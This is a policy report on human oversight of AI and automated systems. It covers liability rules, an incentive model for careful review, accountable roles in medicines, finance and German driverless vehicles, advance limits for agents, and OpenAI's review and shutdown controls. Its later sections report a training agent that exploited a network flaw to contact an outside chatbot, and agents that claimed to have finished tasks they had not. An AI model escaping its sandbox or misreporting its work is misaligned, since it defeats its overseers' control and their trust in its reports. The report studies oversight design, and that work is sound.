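An earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) found a similar asymmetry. About 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose and whose patients were then harmed. Participants were more lenient towards doctors who had followed advice to give the standard treatment, but showed no comparable leniency towards those who had given it against the system's advice. A doctor who uses her own judgement, as a hospital expects of an overseer, may therefore expose herself to a lawsuit.

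### Moving liability off the individual

Some companies and legislators have freed the supervising human from liability. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems are best placed to manage this liability and must accept it.

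The task is narrow enough for an insurer to estimate the cost. In the trial that led to authorisation, the system detected about 87% of patients with the disease and cleared about 91% of those without it. The clinic is still responsible for taking usable photographs and making sure patients who test positive see a specialist.

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI would renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excluded opioids and other drugs prone to misuse. Under the terms announced then, doctors would test the system by reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, but the pilot would not depend on them to catch every later error. Doctronic said it had taken out malpractice insurance covering the AI's decisions. Compensation for a harmed patient depends heavily on the limits and exclusions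 in that policy. Bauer notes that exclusions for generative AI entered the insurance market in January 2026 too.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in protecting the individual. If the government has authorised a car to drive itself, the person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator instead, and can be fined or lose its authorisation. An injured person claims from the vehicle's insurer, which can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

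Under the Act, the user-in-charge becomes responsible again after the car has asked them to take over and given them time to do so. Vasquez had 0.2 seconds of warning. The Act's immunity would not have covered her, though, because it applies to authorised vehicles and hers was an experimental one that needed constant watching.

The Act also keeps one kind of individual liability. A company must nominate a person to be responsible for the safety information it gives the regulator, and that person can commit an offence if the information is false or incomplete. Unlike a driver, the nominee can check the information before the company submits it.

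### When does liability lead to careful review?

Defenders of personal liability argue that people take more care when mistakes cost them money. Suppose an overseer must pay *L* for each of the system's errors that she lets through. The system errs at rate *e*, and she catches a share *h* of its errors without much effort. Her expected cost per case is then *L·e*·(1 − *h*). Careful review raises the share she catches by Δ*h* and costs her *c* in time and effort. It is worth her while only if it saves more than it costs:

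*L·e*·Δ*h* > *c*

If *L* is €2,000, the system errs in 5% of cases, and careful review raises the share of errors caught by 50 percentage points, the review is worth up to €50 per case. The table compares this with other situations, assuming a careful review takes ten minutes and costs €10.

| Situation | *L* | *e* | Δ*h* | Value of review | Will she review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can see the inputs | €2,000 | 5% | 0.5 | €50 | Yes |
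| She cannot see them | €2,000 | 5% | 0.01 | €1 | No |
| She cannot see them, and liability is ten times higher | €20,000 | 5% | 0.01 | €10 | No gain |
| She can see them, and the system is ten times better | €2,000 | 0.5% | 0.5 | €5 | No |

The second row describes someone like the Dutch reviewers, who did not know why the model had selected a file. Liability would have cost such a person close to €100 per case whether she was careful or not. Raising the liability tenfold would have raised that cost tenfold, but a careful review would still have cost her more than it saved. The reviewer in the last row also skips the review, but this may be sensible. If €2,000 is the full harm of an error, she would be spending €10 to prevent €5 of harm.

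Many victims never claim, which lowers *L* in practice. If only one error in 20 leads to a payment, €2,000 becomes €100 on average, and even a well-informed review is worth just €2.50. The formula also assumes that she pays for every error she accepts. The jury experiments suggest that a radiologist may pay more for missing something after disagreeing with the AI. If so, she can reduce her liability by agreeing with it more often, without examining the images any more carefully.

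At Tempe, Δ*h* was high because an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time. The possible penalty included prison, but Vasquez still looked away. Uber's fleet had covered that route about 50,000 times and she had completed it 73 times, so the chance of a fatal error on any one trip must have seemed tiny. Watching an empty road for hours is also tiring, which makes *c* high. Attention fades involuntarily, and a larger penalty does little to prevent this.

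Liability can still be useful when the inputs are hidden, because a person who will have to pay for errors has a reason to demand the inputs or refuse to sign. In the example, seeing the inputs would turn a pointless review into one worth €40 more than it costs, so over 1,000 cases the reviewer should be willing to spend up to €40,000 to get access. If the organisation refused, the job would cost her nearly €100 per case, and she should decline it unless the organisation paid her that much more or agreed to cover the claims. In either case, the organisation would bear the cost of hiding the inputs.

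The reply works for people with bargaining power. A senior surgeon can refuse to use a system, and a hospital group can make access to the inputs a condition of purchase. A safety driver paid by the hour, or a caseworker on a temporary contract, can refuse only by giving up the job, and the employer may find someone else who will sign. People also have to know something is missing before they can demand it. The Lion Air crew could not have asked about MCAS because they did not know it existed.

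For these reasons it usually makes more sense to hold the organisation liable, since it can change every term in the formula except the harm. It can buy a more accurate system, show staff the inputs and give them more time. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that customers cannot tell from a system's output whether capable people oversee it, so a provider has to prove this by promising to pay for failures. The promised sum must exceed the customer's loss, because some failures are impossible to prove. A customer who stands to lose €2,000 and could prove only half of all failures would need a promise of €4,000 to break even. The provider must also have the money, and courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a penalty. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the need to keep human oversight capable as a reason to enforce such a sum.

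After the crash, Uber changed several of these terms, none of which Vasquez could have changed from the driver's seat. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, each car had two people on board, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and the one-second delay was gone. By then Uber had lost permission to test in Arizona and was under federal investigation.

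## What makes a named person's authority over an AI system real?

Uber's safety driver in Tempe could stop the car but not change the job Uber had designed for her. Medicines law, financial regulation and German traffic law have each created a role whose holder has more power than she had, though each role has a different weakness.

### The qualified person in medicines

Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a company that makes medicines in the EU must have at least one "qualified person" permanently at its disposal, normally a scientist with two years' practical experience in the industry. No batch may go on sale until that person has certified it in a register. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, by signing, the person certifies that the company made and checked the batch in line with national law, the medicine's marketing authorisation and good manufacturing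 practice.

The qualified person works from the batch record, which includes the ingredients, production steps, test results and anything that went wrong, and she isn't expected to repeat the laboratory tests. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015). According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, she must fulfil a few duties personally but may leave 21 others to colleagues and quality systems, with continuing assurance that "this reliance is well founded".

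The company cannot lawfully sell the batch without her signature. If she signs carelessly, the authorities may suspend her as soon as they open proceedings, and national law can add other penalties. But the directive does not protect her from disadvantage, whereas EU device law gives a manufacturer's compliance person that protection.

It is hard to measure how well this works because every lawful batch is signed, which leaves no lawful unsigned batches for comparison, but it has failed at least once. In July 2018, European regulators recalled many valsartan blood pressure tablets after finding NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, in an ingredient from a Chinese factory. The contamination had probably begun when the factory changed its process in 2012. Routine tests did not look for NDMA, so it did not appear in the records that qualified persons reviewed. They certified contaminated batches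 for years, even though they had a veto and a good deal to lose.

The job is manageable because one signature can cover a batch of hundreds of thousands of tablets. For AI, the nearest equivalent of a batch is a new version of a model, not a decision about one patient or claimant.

### Senior managers in UK finance

After the financial crisis, the UK amended the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 so that regulators could hold individual executives to account. The senior managers regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must submit a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her if it shows that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

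She sees the reports she asks for, but the regime doesn't give her a batch record. The statement lists her responsibilities but not her powers, so what she can stop depends on her post. The regime has no separate function for AI, so the manager responsible for technology or risk would normally answer for a lending model.

One case under the regime began in April 2018, when TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform. The platform failed, affecting every branch and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, one of them fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its main IT supplier properly. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that the bank checked them well enough.

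Having a named executive did not prevent the failure, but it helped with the problem of many hands because the regulator could start from a document that made Abarca responsible for the IT systems. Evidence that the regime changes behaviour is weaker. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' conduct, but they were describing themselves to their own regulator. Regulators have rarely fined individuals under the regime.

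### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres for it, usually from a control centre. If a parked lorry blocks the lane, the vehicle can stop, propose a way round and send the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre the supervisor orders if it would endanger anyone.

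She does not have to watch the road continuously, because the vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself. German law therefore avoids the hours of unbroken attention that Uber required of its safety drivers. The vehicle's keeper must also store the times when she approved manoeuvres and when the self-driving function was switched on or off.

A supervisor who makes a careless decision can face ordinary negligence claims or prosecution. But the vehicle's keeper is liable to injured people even when not at fault, and must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. Driverless services in Germany are still too small for accident figures to show how well the arrangement works.

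| Role | What the person sees | What the person can stop | What the person risks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified person | The batch record | Sale of a batch | Suspension and national penalties | No comparison group; valsartan shows the limits of the record |
| Senior manager | Whatever reports she obtains | Depends on her post | A fine or a ban | Firms' own opinions; few enforcement cases |
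| Technical supervisor | Data from the vehicle and its proposed manoeuvre | One vehicle, at any time | Negligence claims, largely insured, and prosecution | Too few vehicles |

### Requirements for an AI system

Without changes, none of these roles would suit the council that scores housing benefit claims, but the roles and the failures described earlier suggest what it would have to build.

The caseworker's screen should show the income record the software used, with its date, next to the claimant's own documents. It should also show what the software did not receive, which the valsartan records did not show. An explanation of the score is a poor substitute for this information. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, including one in which the explanations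 were unrelated to how the algorithm worked.

**Override without permission.** In Allegheny County, a worker needed a supervisor's agreement to reject a mandatory label. Such checks may be justified where overrides add more errors than they remove, which the override formula showed is possible. But the council could let an override take effect at once and review it the next day. If it lets only experienced staff override, it should put only their names on the decisions.

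If only disagreement requires a form, agreeing with the AI is quicker. The caseworker could instead log a reason whether she accepts or rejects its recommendation, by marking the document that supports her decision. At 20 seconds each, this would take about 560 hours over 100,000 cases. A later reviewer could check whether the document supports the decision, so this record is harder to fake than a ticked box.

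**Planted errors.** Airports test their screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The council could similarly slip 50 wrong scores a month into the caseload and withdraw them before any letter goes out. If caseworkers caught 30, their detection rate would be about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. The planted errors need to be rare, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This method also tests only for faults that somebody has thought of, so it would not have revealed the nationality indicator to the Dutch reviewers.

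**Power to suspend.** The qualified person's power is strong because nothing happens until she signs. The council could copy this by giving each version of the software permission to run for three months, after which it stops unless the named manager renews the permission. She would also need people available to process claims by hand. Without them, switching the software off would leave tenants unpaid, and she would hesitate to do it.

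Protection from retaliation helps make a named person's authority real. In 2018, UK regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He kept his job. More recently, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, they said the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a disputed event, but such fear would weaken a power to object whatever the reason for the dismissals. For the council's manager, protection could mean direct access to elected councillors and a rule against using override or suspension rates in her appraisal.

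A caseworker who keeps seeing the same fault should be able to report it to the development experts who chose the labels and the threshold, and those experts should have a deadline for replying. The experts should also receive the results of the planted tests. Otherwise they learn nothing from the system's use, and caseworkers go on correcting the same fault case by case, as staff in Allegheny County had to.

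### One person and 100,000 cases

Reviewing 100,000 cases a year at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours. A full-time employee works roughly 1,650 hours a year, so the council would need about ten reviewers. A single manager who did nothing else could review about 9,900 cases.

Putting her name on all 100,000 decisions would therefore be misleading. The reviewers can answer for the cases they read, and she can answer for the things one person can control, which are the samples people check, the thresholds that send a case to a human, and the decision to suspend.

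Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of cases. Each month she reads 83 random cases, which takes about 14 hours, and she has committed to suspending the software if it got five or more of them wrong. The table shows how likely that is in any one month.

| True error rate | She recognises every error | She recognises 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 4% | 24% | 5% |
| 10% | 93% | 56% |

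If she recognises every error, she will suspend a normally performing system about once every three years and will probably notice a sudden collapse within a month. She could still miss a doubling of the error rate for several months. The last column shows why planting errors is useful. If she doesn't know that she misses 40% of mistakes, she will think her monthly check is much more sensitive than it is.

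A random sample also provides little information about small groups. If 2% of claimants are self-employed, her 1,000 cases a year will include about 20 of them. Dutch officials saw the pattern in their model's selections only when they looked at the thousand highest scores together. She should therefore also sample high scores and include extra cases from groups she has reason to worry about.

Thresholds determine which claims the reviewers spend their time on. With two reviewers instead of ten, the council can have people read about 20,000 claims, so someone has to decide which ones. Reviewing every proposed rejection would protect tenants from wrongful refusals but leave nobody to look for wrongful payments. The named person should make that choice in writing, because no caseworker can make it while working on a single file.

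### Limits for agents

Sampling works for decisions that can wait or be reversed, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps in an hour, some of which cannot be undone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of limits set in advance into a fuller account of what the person in charge has to do.

Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings on her behalf, each time for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, it disproportionately turns down students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would object to that pattern but could not have seen it in any one refusal. She could have prevented it by approving every message herself, but then she would have had no reason to use an agent.

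Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It contains the agent's purposes, the boundaries of what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules run out, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a human. For the council, an agenda might look like this:

| Part of the agenda | Example for a benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Complete claims quickly and pay tenants what the law allows |
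| Boundaries | It may request documents and prepare a payment. It may not reject a claim or contact a landlord |
| Considerations | A missing document counts for little if the council never sent a reminder |
| Handover conditions | The claimant disputes a record, or requests for documents in one district double within a week |

The person in charge then inspects what the agent did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues set three technical conditions for this. The system must be able to represent the agenda as reasons that can outweigh one another, not only as a flat list of rules. Its records must let a person compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, so they can't contain more justifications than anyone has time to read. Revisions must reach the agent reliably and soon, without retraining the whole model each time.

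They also argue that she must answer for harm within her role even when she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. Answering means giving reasons, and she is to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If the agent ignored a well-written agenda, the provider must also answer, and neither party's duty reduces the other's. The distinction between answering and being blamed is sound, but an employer or a newspaper may not make it. A council that adopted this view would need to write the distinction into its disciplinary rules.

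The proposal is a philosophical argument, and nobody has yet measured how well such agendas work. It covers one person directing one or more agents. Baum and colleagues leave organisations and groups of interacting agents to later work, so the proposal only partly fits the council. They concede that current agents do not seem to meet their three conditions in any demanding sense. They cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would mislead anyone who relied on those reports. They conclude that organisations should wait before using agents for high-risk purposes that need this kind of oversight.

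They consider advance limits compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, but leave open whether writing a detailed agenda modifies the system so substantially that the deployer takes on the provider's duties.

### Who can stop a model at OpenAI?

OpenAI has published more than most companies about who reviews and halts its models. In November 2026 it described its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises in detail. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

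OpenAI can also stop research models centrally. Its *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the Control Room itself fails. Most organisations have nothing as fast, but the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a flaw in network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours. A faster shutdown system shortens that delay only if people know who may use it and how sure they have to be.

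The November account names two bodies but no individual. At least under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leaders may approve or reject, so its members are advisers in this report's terms.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, comes closer to individual authority. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. The team writes a structured argument that a training run is safe, and someone from another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent. The reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety argument and for the response to incidents,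 and this counts in performance reviews.

Unlike the November account, these guidelines attach a power and a consequence to a post. But they identify job titles instead of people, and the company was still putting them into practice. The consequence is also internal, since the employer that wants a model released also writes the performance review. Job titles can change as well. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. The safety veto is weaker if its holder is also responsible for research results or reports to someone who is. OpenAI could strengthen the veto by publishing the holders' names and requiring the board committee's consent before removing any of them.

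### Does naming one person create a scapegoat?

Green studied 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they do harm. People cannot reliably provide this oversight, and their presence makes a bad system look safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person overseeing the system.

Green gives the example of Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called "sloppy". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to use the system.

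This objection is strong against naming a frontline worker, but much weaker against naming the person who decided to use the system and can withdraw it. If Detroit's rules had made the chief the accountable person, he could not so easily have treated the arrest as somebody else's mistake. UK regulators take this approach under the senior managers regime when they fine a chief information officer for failing to supervise a supplier. But a company can still name a middle manager without a budget as the accountable person. A regulator can test for that by asking what she has stopped, and what consequences she would face for stopping something now.

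The second half of Green's objection applies even if the right person has the title. A respected manager's signature may reassure the public about software that nobody should be using. Green argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

### Justifying the system before use

Green wants to replace human oversight as the main safeguard with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, no matter who reviews the output. It would then have to publish the justification for public review, and could not use the algorithm until that review approved it.

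Such evidence can be obtained. The randomised trial in Colorado, in which teams with a risk score made better choices, is close to what Green asks for, and its results are more encouraging than one would expect from his 2022 survey of the research. A small council could not run a trial of that size for every product, but it could at least run a planted-error test before launch to check whether its own caseworkers notice wrong scores under a normal workload. Public approval is also a poor fit for a private bank, where a regulator or the board would have to take the public's place.

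Johann Laux (2024) has the same doubt about overseers but reaches a different answer. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, he borrows from how democracies treat officials, whom they do not simply trust to behave well. His principles include requiring justification, limiting terms, making some decisions collectively, limiting each institution's powers and letting others review what overseers do. Since caseworkers and the people who check them will sometimes fail, the council could have caseworkers judge claims, a separate team recheck a sample without seeing the first answer, and an outside auditor examine the work of both.

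Much of this is compatible with giving a named person authority. The council could publish its justification, including the error rate at which the software must stop. The manager would then run the samples and have the power to suspend the software, and an auditor could check whether she used it when errors reached that rate. The published limit would protect her from pressure to keep the system running and give others a standard for judging her. A fixed term would make her less likely to defend a system simply because she had run it for years.

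Collective decisions make it less clear who is responsible, so a panel that votes on suspending the software should record each member's vote. The manager should be able to suspend the software alone but need the panel's agreement to restart it. She may also use public approval as an excuse, saying that the councillors accepted the risk. They accepted it on the evidence they had, so she must tell them when the samples no longer support that decision. Appointing her also doesn't replace the justification for using the software. The incentive model gave little reason to expect careful review from people who cannot see the inputs, and the same is true of a manager whose reports omit them. If the council cannot show before launch that its staff catch the errors that matter, it should not switch the software on.
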